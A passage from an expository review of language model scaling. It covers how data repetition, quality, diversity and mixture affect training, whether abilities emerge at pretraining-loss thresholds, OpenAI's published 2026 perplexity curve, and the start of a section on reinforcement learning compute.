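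The effect of repeating data also depends on model design. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, mixture-of-experts models outperformed dense models with the same number of active parameters for up to 16 passes over the data but did worse at 32. With strong enough dropout, they outperformed dense models even beyond 64 passes. R can also differ between parts of a corpus. GPT-3's training covered its Wikipedia articles 3.4 times but most of its web pages less than once.

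### Quality as a multiplier on compute

Researchers usually express the quality of training text as a compute multiplier. If training on corpus A reaches a given score with half the compute that corpus B needs, A has a multiplier of 2 over B. This is a measure of effective compute in which only the text varies. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026), for example, reports average multipliers of 1.27 to 2.42 for its document selection method, depending on the method it is compared with.

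A multiplier depends on the tests used to measure it as well as on the training text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) questions how anyone could rank a mathematical proof, a poem and a news article without a purpose in mind. Its method scores web documents by their similarity to practice questions from chosen benchmarks, then keeps the highest-scoring tenth. Over 500 training runs, between 10¹⁹ and 10²² FLOP, this gave a multiplier of 2.1 over DCLM-Baseline, a heavily filtered public corpus, and 4.7 over unfiltered text. The models did best on the tests that had guided the selection, but their broader abilities were somewhat weaker.

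The multiplier also changes with scale. In the same experiments, keeping the top 3 percent of text worked best at 10²⁰ FLOP, and keeping the top 30 percent was projected to work best at 10²³ FLOP. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared 670 million tokens of raw text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with five filtered versions of the same text. For a model with 15 million parameters, four of the five filtered versions stayed ahead of the raw text however long training went on. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the raw text eventually beat all five. Adding documents with their words in random order also eventually helped the 330-million-parameter model, perhaps because related words still appear near each other.

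Much of this reversal comes from repetition. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so a long run repeated them hundreds of times. Mohri and colleagues estimate that a raw crawl of 240 trillion tokens would overtake a standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ FLOP, a thousand times Sacks's figure for today's leading models. Filtering therefore remains useful at current levels of compute, but its multiplier shrinks as compute grows relative to the supply of text.

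*Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found the opposite for German, where text is scarcer. Models trained repeatedly on a small, information-dense subset continued to outperform models trained on new, randomly selected text well past four passes. The two findings are compatible if the German models had not reached the point where raw text starts to win, which Mohri and colleagues saw only with large models and long training.

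### How much progress came from data

If better text acts like extra compute, some of the yearly efficiency gains described earlier must come from text rather than model design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the two contributions separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public corpus and an open model recipe reflecting public knowledge at the time, including the architecture, optimizer and learning-rate schedule. They then trained models with combinations of these recipes and corpora at several compute budgets up to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

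The recipes range from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The corpora range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, to Ultra-FineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to pick out text that improves models.

Patel and Han ranked the results by average score on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks that consist mostly of multiple-choice questions. They could not rank them by loss on a fixed text because the training corpora differed. A model best predicts text similar to its training data, so any test text would favour the corpora that resemble it. OLMES scores are noisier than loss, so Patel and Han repeated runs with different random seeds.

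| Change from 2019 to 2025, at 10¹⁹ FLOP | Gain in compute efficiency | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 12.0 times | 1.5 times |
| Better model design | 3.7 times | 1.2 times |
| Both, if the gains multiply | 44 times | 1.9 times |

The yearly figures and the last row are calculated from the two published gains. Multiplying these gains is reasonable because the effects of data and model design were mostly independent. The sum of one effect for the corpus and one for the recipe accounted for 88 percent of the variation in scores. On a logarithmic scale, about two thirds of the total gain came from data. The 1.2-fold yearly gain from model design is close to the estimate in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which is 1.3-fold excluding data.

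These numbers are for small models. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. Even the 2019 corpus would be large enough to supply those tokens without repetition, so the experiment provides little evidence about the value of having more text. Careful selection is also unusually valuable for small models because they have little capacity to spare for poor text. Patel and Han expect this benefit to shrink for large models, citing filtering experiments by Mohri and colleagues.

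The comparison probably understates the importance of model design for another reason. Many design changes made large runs possible by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory, but they help small runs little. Patel and Han therefore reject the conclusion that work on models mattered much less than work on data. Gundlach and colleagues found that the advantage of transformers grows with scale, which also suggests that small runs understate the importance of model design.

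The choice of benchmarks may bias the result in the same direction. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* observes that developers tune their filters against standard tests, so part of the twelvefold gain could come from corpora that increasingly resemble the test questions. Easy questions also don't measure abilities that appear only in much larger models. The result is good evidence that, at least at this scale, changing the training text can move a compute threshold about as far as several years of better model design. It doesn't establish that the ratio between the two gains holds for leading models.

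### The number of distinct tasks

The amount, repetition and quality of training data all affect how efficiently a model learns. Diversity can also affect which solution it learns. The clearest evidence for this comes from in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt without changing its parameters.

Ordinary text doesn't divide neatly into tasks, so Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, built training data from tasks they could count. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. Each sequence contains up to 16 examples of one task, and each example has eight random inputs x and an answer y, the sum of the inputs weighted by w, plus some noise. The transformer has to predict each answer from its inputs and the earlier examples. M is the number of different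 tasks in the training data. Every sequence has new inputs and new noise, so the researchers could change M while keeping the number of sequences the same.

A model can solve this problem in two ways. It can memorize the M training tasks and average them, giving each one a weight proportional to

exp(−(sum of squared errors of that task on the prompt) / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise, here 0.25. This is the best possible method for tasks from the training set. The alternative, ridge regression, ignores the training tasks and calculates w from the prompt:

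w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

X is the table of inputs in the prompt, y is the list of answers, and I is the identity matrix. This method is best when a task could be any list of numbers drawn from a bell curve.

Suppose each task meant multiplying x by a single number w, the training data contained only w = 1 and w = 4, and a prompt showed that x = 1 gives 2 and x = 2 gives 4. The memorizing method picks w = 1, which fits the prompt better than w = 4, and predicts 3 for x = 3. Ridge regression calculates w = 10/5.25 ≈ 1.9 and predicts 5.7, close to the true answer of 6.

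The main transformer had 8 layers and trained on 128 million sequences. With up to about 64 training tasks, it behaved like the memorizing method, doing well on those tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of training tasks grew, it gradually improved on new tasks, and at 2¹⁵ (32,768) training tasks it matched ridge regression.

Raventós and colleagues located the threshold by adding sequences without adding tasks. More training moved the model away from ridge regression when there were 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks or fewer, and towards it when there were 2¹⁵ or more. They infer that the change would become perfectly sharp with unlimited sequences per task. At any fixed amount of training, though, error changes gradually with M, and one can see the threshold only by comparing plots for different amounts of training.

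Below the threshold, a smaller transformer moved towards ridge regression early in training and then away from it as it memorized the tasks. Its ability to handle new tasks would therefore rise and then fall on a plot against training tokens, D. Above the threshold, the transformer kept improving. Training four times as long did not move the threshold.

Increasing model size can also hinder the ability. The smaller transformer, with 4 layers, had a threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, well below that of the main model. With 2¹³ tasks and plenty of training, the smaller model would probably learn the general method, while the larger one would shift towards memorizing. Weight decay lowered the threshold. Using a longer list of numbers for each task raised it, to roughly 2¹⁵ for 16 numbers and 2¹⁶ for 32. That growth is slow compared with the space of possible tasks, which expands exponentially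 with the length of the list.

The experiment shows that a diversity threshold can exist, but it can't establish a value for language models. Raventós and colleagues note that nobody has a clear way to divide a text corpus into tasks and count them.

### Rare items that come in clusters

A count of tasks leaves out other properties of natural text, such as how words cluster. A rare name may be absent from thousands of documents and then appear ten times on one page. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this clustering, which it calls burstiness, produces in-context learning.

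The experiments used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. A training sequence contained eight images with their labels, followed by a ninth image for the transformer to label. In a bursty sequence, the character in the ninth image had already appeared three times among the first eight. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either memorize the labels or copy the right one from earlier in the sequence.

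Two tests separated these strategies. In the first, the model saw four examples of each of two new characters, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random, so it had to rely on the examples. In the second, it had to label a familiar character that did not appear among the examples, which required memory. Random guessing would be right half the time in the first test and usually 1 time in 1,600 in the second.

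| Change to the training data | Learning from the prompt | Memory for labels |
|---|---|---|
| More bursty sequences | Better | Worse |
| 1,600 characters instead of 100 | Better | Worse |
| 12,800 characters, made by rotating and flipping images | Better still | Worse still |
| Several possible labels for each character | Better | Not described |
| More variation among drawings of a character | Better | Worse |

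Learning from the prompt required both burstiness and a large number of rare characters. The transformer's design and training objective stayed the same, so the difference came from the data. Design also mattered, because two older kinds of network with the same number of parameters never beat chance on the first test, even with training data that worked for the transformer.

Large language models can both remember facts and learn from a prompt, whereas the models in these experiments got worse at one as they got better at the other. Chan and colleagues removed most of this tradeoff by making some characters much more common than others. They made the frequency of the kth most common character proportional to 1/k^α. With α = 0, every character is equally common, and the model learned only from the prompt. With α = 1 and 12,800 characters, the ten most common ones make up about 29 percent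 of the data. The model then memorized those ten and could still learn from the prompt, though it never memorized the rare ones. With higher values of α, the model could no longer learn from the prompt.

Word frequencies in natural languages also follow this pattern, with α close to 1. The match is suggestive, but Chan and colleagues warn that the best value may depend on the training setup. Because their experiments used images and a single prediction per sequence, the results show a plausible cause of in-context learning in language models but don't measure how much it contributes.

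### A new ability at the same N and D

In both experiments an ability appeared without more parameters or more training examples. The same can happen with text. Muennighoff and colleagues trained models with 4.2 billion parameters on 84 billion tokens each, and replaced part of the English text with Python code. Scores on a test of simple reasoning and a test of turning structured data into sentences jumped as soon as the mixture included code. They suggest that training on code helps a model track changing information over long passages. Average performance on English tasks held steady until code made up more than half of the data.

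Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) varied the mixture in finer steps in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They trained models on a total of 32 billion tokens of invented biographies and web text, then tested whether the models could complete facts such as a person's birthplace.

| Model | Biographies | Share of data with almost no recall | Where recall appears |
|---|---|---|---|
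| 70 million parameters | 320,000 | 10 to 25 percent | Improves steadily above 30 percent |
| 410 million parameters | 1.28 million | 10 to 30 percent | 80 percent accuracy at a share of 40 percent |

All the models in a row have the same N, D and C, so a plot against any of these would put them at the same point on the horizontal axis, some with the ability and some without it. The scoring rule can't explain the change, because Gu and colleagues saw a transition in the loss too. A shortage of repetition alone doesn't explain it either. With a 20 percent share, they extended training of the smaller model to 512 billion tokens, so that it was trained on each biography about 3,000 times, and recall stayed near zero. They attribute this to competition for limited capacity, much as Huang and colleagues do for rare tasks.

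Their remedy was to discard some of the biographies. When they kept a quarter of the 1.28 million and repeated those more often, the larger model's accuracy over the whole set rose from near zero to 23.5 percent, so it had learned nearly everything that remained. Keeping 56 percent gave 39.8 percent accuracy, but with 62.5 percent, accuracy fell back to near zero. More variety therefore hurt recall, although it pushed the transformers of Raventós and colleagues to find a general method. With a fixed number of tokens, each additional fact or task leaves fewer examples of the others. This hurts when the model has to remember each one individually, but can help when a single rule covers them all.

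## Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is a result of training and depends on its inputs, including parameters, tokens, compute and text quality. A larger model, more text, a better optimiser or a cleaner corpus should each lower the loss on a fixed sample of text, so loss can be used to compare models with very different training recipes. For example, Gopher and Chinchilla used about the same amount of compute, but Chinchilla has a lower estimated loss and stronger abilities.

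In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most methods in AI only harness the intelligence that comes from a single process, training a compressor on a very large dataset. Compression and prediction are equivalent because a program can store a token in about −log₂(p) bits if a model gave it probability p. In the "sky" example, the three words had probabilities of 0.5, 0.125 and 0.25, so they take up 1, 3 and 2 bits. The average of 2 bits per word is the loss of 1.386 in different units.

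A model's final loss can't be measured until the model has been trained, which is a drawback of using loss as a measure of scale. Researchers can partly get around this by using scaling laws to predict the final loss from small runs. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because it helps predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, though that prediction depends on how closely ability follows loss.

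### Models with the same loss

Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of the same text, four parts English to one part Chinese. They kept the tokenizer and the network design fixed, saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens, and tested the copies on 12 tasks. The three training runs produced roughly 200 points, so the curves have far fewer gaps than the plots with four GPT-3 models.

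The tasks came in English and Chinese pairs.

| Kind of task | English test | Chinese test | Scores as the loss falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | TriviaQA | NLPCC-KBQA | Improve from the start |
| Choosing the likeliest continuation | HellaSwag | ClozeT | Improve from the start |
| Reading comprehension | RACE | C3 | Improve from the start |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | WinoGrande | CLUEWSC | Improve from the start |
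| Exam questions | MMLU | C-Eval | Stay at chance until about 2.2 |
| Mathematical word problems | GSM8K | GSM8K in translation | Stay at chance until about 2.2 |

On each task, the points from all three models fell on a single curve. At a loss of about 2.0, for example, TriviaQA scores were indistinguishable across the three model sizes. The rank correlation between loss and TriviaQA score was −0.996, where −1 would mean that every fall in loss came with a higher score. For MMLU it was only −0.804, because scores vary randomly along the flat part of the curve.

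A model saved partway through training has not yet had its learning rate lowered, which is the problem that distorted the 2020 scaling laws. Du and colleagues therefore also trained 28 smaller models, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule. These models had 300 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens each. They largely fell on common curves too. None of them did clearly better than chance on the exam questions or the word problems, so a forecaster with only their scores on those tasks would have seen no improvement.

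Du and colleagues partly checked this result on models trained by others, using losses and scores read off published charts for four of Meta's LLaMA models. Most of the points again lay on one curve. The exception was the 65-billion-parameter model, which did worse than smaller models with the same loss during the first tenth of its training. Du and colleagues suspect that Meta had smoothed the curves, but they could not check this without the intermediate checkpoints. All the models in the study were dense transformers, so the result may not extend to mixture-of-experts models.

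### A definition based on loss

From these results, Du and colleagues propose a new definition. An ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower pretraining loss have it. If chance performance counts as zero, the score on an emergent ability is

score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where L is the loss, η is the threshold, and f increases as L falls. The size thresholds in earlier work follow from η by the conversion in the section on axes.

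Defining emergence by pretraining loss helps explain why some small models outperform larger ones. LLaMA-13B's higher MMLU score than GPT-3 is puzzling if emergence depends on model size, but not if a small model can reach a low loss by training on more and better text. The definition also makes emergence look less dramatic. Du and colleagues describe scores that climb gradually once the loss drops below 2.2, so the curve bends at the threshold rather than jumping.

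Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics to check whether the scoring rule had created the bend in the accuracy curve. The probability the model gave to the correct option also stayed flat until loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score, here the sum of the squared errors in the probabilities of all four options, improved even while loss was above that threshold. This might seem to support Schaeffer and colleagues' view that small models were making hidden progress.

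But a Brier score can improve without any knowledge of the answers. A model that always puts all its confidence in option A has an error of 0 on the quarter of questions it gets right and 2 on the rest, so it averages 1.5. A model that gives each of the four options a probability of 0.25 has an error of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75 on every question. A drop from 1.5 to 0.75 therefore shows only that the model has stopped being confident without reason. At losses above the threshold, Du and colleagues' models did no better than 0.75. This result is the best evidence in the study that the flat stretch is real, at least for exam questions.

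The claim about prediction is less convincing. Du and colleagues say that extrapolating from models with higher loss cannot reveal every ability, which is true when the only results available are from before performance starts to rise. But models of different sizes share the same curve of performance against loss, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model passed the threshold during a run that used about 2.7 × 10²² FLOP by the 6ND rule. The run for the 32-billion-parameter model used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, or 18 times as much. A developer who trained the small model first would have known the loss at which the large one would begin to answer exam questions, and could have used a scaling law to estimate when it would reach that loss.

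So an ability can be emergent under this definition and still be predictable from a smaller model, if researchers train the smaller model long enough. The method fails when the ability's loss threshold is below the lowest loss the smaller model can reach, in which case researchers have to train the larger model before they can observe the ability.

### Why four tests might share a threshold

Du and colleagues call it surprising that exam questions and word problems, in two languages, all become possible at a loss of 2.2. They suggest that scores on the four tests stay flat for longer because these tests are harder than the other eight. Difficulty could explain why these abilities come late, but not why knowledge of law or history should appear at the same loss as multi-step arithmetic.

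The format of the tests doesn't explain it either. RACE consists of multiple-choice exam questions with worked examples in the prompt, much like MMLU, and its scores rise from the start. The word problems have free-form answers, and their prompts show step-by-step reasoning, unlike the MMLU prompts.

Part of the coincidence may come from counting four tests when there are really two, since one word-problem test is a translation of the other and C-Eval is a Chinese counterpart of MMLU. Du and colleagues applied continuous metrics only to the two exams, so the evidence against a scoring effect doesn't cover the word problems. GSM8K problems take several steps, and only a correct final answer earns credit, so this scoring rule could have produced the flat stretch.

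The loss axis also places events close together that were far apart in training. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a loss floor of 1.69 for their text. With that floor and their compute exponent of 0.154, going from a loss of 2.3 to 2.1 takes about 13 times as much compute. Du and colleagues used different text, so this is only a rough guide, but two abilities that both seem to appear at a loss of "about 2.2" could require very different amounts of compute.

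Another possibility is that models of every size learn the contents of a given corpus in roughly the same order. Abilities learned at the same stage would then appear at the same loss, even if they had nothing else in common. Du and colleagues mention that a model may already have mastered some patterns, such as adding numbers, while it still fits the corpus as a whole poorly. If this explanation is right, the shared threshold depends on the mixture of text, and adding more mathematics should move the threshold for word problems but leave the one for exams roughly where it was. The study used a single corpus, so its results cannot distinguish this explanation from a shared underlying skill.

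### OpenAI's loss curve

Until November 2026, outsiders had little loss data for leading commercial models. Pachocki then published OpenAI's figures because he wants developers to adopt perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. OpenAI measured its models after pretraining and before any further training, on a fixed sample of its internal code kept out of the training data. *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) reports the main values as log-perplexities, another name for the loss. The last two columns are calculated from these values.

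| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Unnamed model with new results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range that Pachocki singles out for the future | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

These values can't be compared with Du and colleagues' threshold of 2.2, which is much higher, because code is more predictable than a mixture of web pages and the tokenizers differ.

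The difference in loss between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76 looks small for such a large difference in ability. GPT-4 could not do research mathematics, whereas the later model produced results that OpenAI called groundbreaking, as quoted in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The lower loss means only that the later model gave the correct token a somewhat higher probability on average. If the ability to solve open problems depends mainly on loss, it must appear within a narrow range of loss.

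That assumption is very uncertain. The threshold of 0.76 comes from one company's models, and OpenAI identified it after the results appeared. The models also differ in how much training they received after pretraining, which the base model's loss doesn't measure. The data fit the presence claim, with a threshold somewhere between the losses of the earlier models and 0.76, but they don't show that loss caused the difference.

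Pachocki forecasts transformative abilities in the next range, 0.68 to 0.70, but Aubard notes that Pachocki presents the range as an extrapolation and does not know which abilities might appear there. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI developers, made the same complaint about the whole chart. In a post reproduced in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), he wrote that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would fall where on the chart's loss axis. He is right about the published record for OpenAI's models, but forecasters outside the company could hardly have tried, since they didn't have the losses.

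### The acceleration of 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, studied the same data for METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems. They plotted the losses of OpenAI's released models against release date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, leaving out a newer internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

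If an ability has a loss threshold, the rate affects how soon models reach it. Going from a loss of 0.76 to 0.69 would take just over three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one.

METR now gives a range of about 4 to 10 times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. Such a wide range is unsurprising with so few models on one side of the break. The chart's horizontal axis also shows dates rather than a measure of scale. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomes the chart but would like to see the same plot with training FLOP there instead. Without that plot, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI used much more compute in 2026 or used its compute better.

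One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved its problems. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company would also have had enough spare compute by then for several larger runs in quick succession. gw estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, long enough for another large run of three to four months. On this account, the steep segment is temporary and ends once OpenAI has caught up.

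The individual losses fit this explanation. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being almost three years apart, and that improvement resumes with GPT-5.3. A trend line fitted to a period of little improvement will have a shallow slope, so any recovery will look like a large multiple of that slope.

Kaplan published Anthropic's losses two weeks after OpenAI's. Techkoll reports METR's view that they also seem to fall faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the earlier years. This roughly fits the explanation that OpenAI's acceleration is mostly recovery from a stall, since a company that hadn't stalled should then show a weaker break. The remaining acceleration would need another cause, though the sizes of the two breaks can't be compared directly because the companies measured loss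 on different text.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but thinks it possible, and adds that OpenAI admits the sample of held-out text is small. A small sample makes every point on the curve less certain, but it would not by itself make the later models look better than the earlier ones.

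A more specific worry is that the chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer. OpenAI moved from the cl100k tokenizer to the larger o200k with GPT-4o in 2024. A larger vocabulary usually splits a text into fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. If OpenAI made no correction, models after the switch would look worse than they are, and the curve would miss some real progress between 2023 and 2025. The early segment would then be too flat and the ratio of 7.1 too high. The switch could not produce a break in February 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again then.

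A third version of the worry is about which text is used to measure loss. Recent models train on more code, so their loss on code may have fallen faster than their loss on everything else. A chart of loss on web pages or books could then show a gentler fall.

Combined ability scores, however, show no matching break. In a December 2026 research note, three METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use long outputs as well as in base-model loss, and that the balance between the two has shifted over time at OpenAI. Techkoll stresses that METR presents this as a hypothesis and reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports. A measurement artefact would also explain why ability shows no break. Either way, the discrepancy is a reason not to treat OpenAI's loss curve as a direct record of ability over time.

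### Tokenizers and bytes

The tokenizer problem has a standard solution. Researchers add up the loss over a whole text and divide by the number of bytes (units of storage, roughly one per English letter) instead of the number of tokens. Dividing by ln 2 as well converts the result to bits:

bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) / (number of bytes × ln 2)

The next table applies this to two imaginary models reading the same 1,000 bytes of text.

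| Model | Tokens | Loss per token | Total loss | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vocabulary | 250 | 1.00 | 250 | 0.361 |
| Large vocabulary | 200 | 1.20 | 240 | 0.346 |

The model with the large vocabulary has a higher loss per token, but it assigns the whole text a higher probability, so plotting against loss per token would put the two models in the wrong order. Du and colleagues avoided this problem by using one tokenizer throughout, and they recommend comparing different developers' models by a normalised loss on a public test text.

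### The choice of text

Normalising loss by bytes does not settle which text to measure it on, and any choice favours models trained on similar text. Du and colleagues cite Shin and colleagues, who found that when models are trained on different corpora, the one with lower perplexity does not always learn better from examples in the prompt.

Researchers studying loss-to-loss relationships plot models' loss on one text against their loss on another text or on a set of test questions, and see which changes in training move a model off the line. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, found that the training data determines the line. Model size and replacing a transformer with Mamba, a quite different kind of network, had little effect. This fits Du and colleagues' finding that models of different sizes fall on the same curve when trained on the same corpus, and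 suggests that the curve will shift when the corpus changes. A loss threshold such as 2.2 therefore needs to be reported with the training corpus, much as a compute threshold needs to be reported with the training recipe.

In practice, the choice of test text may matter less than this suggests. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models, which were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and had 8 billion to a trillion parameters. It used test texts newer than any of the training data and corrected the losses for tokenizer differences. A linear formula based on the base model's loss and the release date accounted for 90 percent of the variation in a combined ability score.

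Ivanov repeated the analysis with code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture. The three losses correlated strongly and gave similar results, though individual datasets within each mixture did not always agree as well. This is a fair reply to the complaint that OpenAI tested its models only on code, but an indirect one, because none of the 19 models came from OpenAI's closed series. A company that abruptly increased the share of code in its training data could still get a misleading curve.

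The formula also needs a release date because, at a fixed loss, the ability score still rose by 6.9 points a year. Ivanov attributes this rise mainly to advances after pretraining, which the next section covers. Models with equal loss therefore have similar abilities only if their later training is also similar.

### The unknown floor

According to Aubard, Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code. Without that value, nobody can say how much of the remaining error an improvement removes.

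The table uses Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent for compute to estimate how much effective compute would grow over two steps on OpenAI's curve, under three guesses at the loss floor.

| Assumed floor | From 0.91 to 0.76 | From 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 times | 1.9 times |
| 0.50 | 19 times | 7.7 times |
| 0.65 | about 270 times | about 710 times |

The exponent comes from ordinary text and may be wrong for code, so only the contrast between the rows is informative. The step to Pachocki's next range is smaller than the last one if the floor is zero, but larger if the floor is 0.65, even though it covers less than half the distance on the loss axis. A straight trend line through the losses doesn't account for this and would eventually fall below any floor.

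The floor also affects how sudden an ability looks. When the loss is close to the floor, a drop of 0.01 is a large share of the remaining reducible loss, and several abilities might appear within that drop. Plotting them against the logarithm of the reducible loss would spread them out, but this requires a value for the floor.

Researchers usually estimate the floor, the lowest achievable loss, by fitting a scaling law with a constant term, which works only when some models are already close to the floor. OpenAI could try this with 13 models and their training compute, but it has published only the losses. Finding a threshold in raw loss doesn't require knowing the floor, so Du and colleagues could locate theirs at 2.2 without estimating the floor for their corpus.

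### Equal loss and unequal abilities

Loss is an average over every token in a text, so two models can reach the same loss in different ways. If nine tenths of a test text is ordinary prose and one tenth is mathematics, one model could predict the prose slightly better and the other could predict the mathematics much better, yet both could have the same loss.

| Model | Loss on prose | Loss on mathematics | Average loss |
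|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Lopsided | 1.95 | 2.45 | 2.00 |

The lopsided model gives the correct token in mathematics a typical probability of about 9 percent, compared with 14 percent for the even model. Only one of them could therefore have an ability that depends on mathematics, even though their overall loss is identical.

Du and colleagues acknowledge that the probability of a correct answer depends on the loss for that answer to that question, which need not match the average loss over the corpus. Losses vary between documents, and if the training text contains nothing like the question, the result depends on how well the model generalises, which can vary with model size. Their single curves show that these differences stayed small in their models. All of those models learned from the same mixture of data, so there was little reason for any of them to be unusually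 strong or weak on particular kinds of text.

Tay and colleagues found that models with the same pretraining loss but different architectures can perform differently after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), Liu and colleagues examined how model size and the training algorithm affect results at equal loss. Networks that predict the pretraining text equally well can have internal solutions that are not equally useful for other tasks.

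Du and colleagues reply that Liu and colleagues' theory applies only to models close to the minimum possible loss, and that large language models are far from it. They add that they tested their models by prompting alone, without fine-tuning. The first point seems sound for now. Many developers train small models on far more text than they used to, but having too few parameters still limits a small model, so extra text brings it near the lowest loss it can reach at its size, which is still above the minimum possible for the text. The second point narrows their claim considerably. Companies train nearly every model further before releasing it, so a finding about prompted base models doesn't guarantee that released models with equal base loss will have equal abilities.

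### Lower loss with fewer right answers

Even on a single task, a model with lower loss can be less accurate, because loss depends on confidence as well as correctness. Three imaginary models that answer two-option questions can illustrate this. Each model has the same confidence in every answer it gives.

| Model | Share of answers right | Confidence in its answers | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
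| Hesitant | 90% | 0.60 | 0.55 | 1.74 |
| Well calibrated | 80% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.65 |
| Overconfident | 90% | 0.999 | 0.69 | 2.00 |

The hesitant model's loss is −0.9 × ln 0.60 − 0.1 × ln 0.40 = 0.55. The model with the most wrong answers has the lowest loss, and the overconfident model's loss is no lower than that of a model that guesses at random. If ability means the share of right answers, a plot of these three models against loss would show ability decreasing as loss decreases.

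In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) show more generally that a more confident model gets the better perplexity only if its accuracy rises enough to justify the extra confidence. They also prove that if a transformer of a common type predicts some sequence correctly and confidently, there is another sequence that it gets wrong with very low perplexity. Low perplexity on a text therefore doesn't guarantee that the model predicted every token correctly.

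Ivanov imagines an extreme case, a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The model could still be arbitrarily capable at nearly everything.

Recalibration, which rescales a model's probabilities without changing which answer it ranks first, partly solves this problem. Raising the hesitant model's confidence from 0.60 to 0.90, to match its accuracy, lowers its loss to 0.33, below that of the model that gets 80 percent right. This works neatly here because, unlike real models, each model in the example is equally confident about every answer.

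The problem affects plots of emergence more when the models are more varied. Du and colleagues compared models that shared a corpus, a design and a training objective, so their confidence probably changed in similar ways as they improved, and loss ranked them correctly. Loss may misrank models from different companies, which don't necessarily share these features.

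## Reinforcement learning and thinking time

After pretraining, developers train most models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, and many models now also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Pretraining loss does not capture the effect of either. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI acknowledges that a chain of thought does not reduce a model's perplexity. The loss test requires the model to predict the next token immediately, so the model cannot reason first.

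### Measuring the two inputs

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model gets a problem with a checkable answer and writes several attempts at it. A program gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the tokens of better-than-average attempts more probable and those of worse-than-average attempts less probable. If two attempts out of eight are right, the average reward is 0.25, so the right attempts get a weight of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

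The compute for this stage is one possible scale measure. Writing a token takes about 2N operations, where N is the number of active parameters, and learning from it takes about 6N, as in pretraining. If the model writes S tokens over the whole stage, then

C_RL ≈ 8NS

The measure of scale for thinking time is the number of tokens T that a model writes per question, or the compute this requires, about 2NT. If the model makes k attempts and picks the best or most common answer, the compute is 2NkT. Both formulas leave out the compute for comparisons between tokens, which becomes large when a chain of thought is long.

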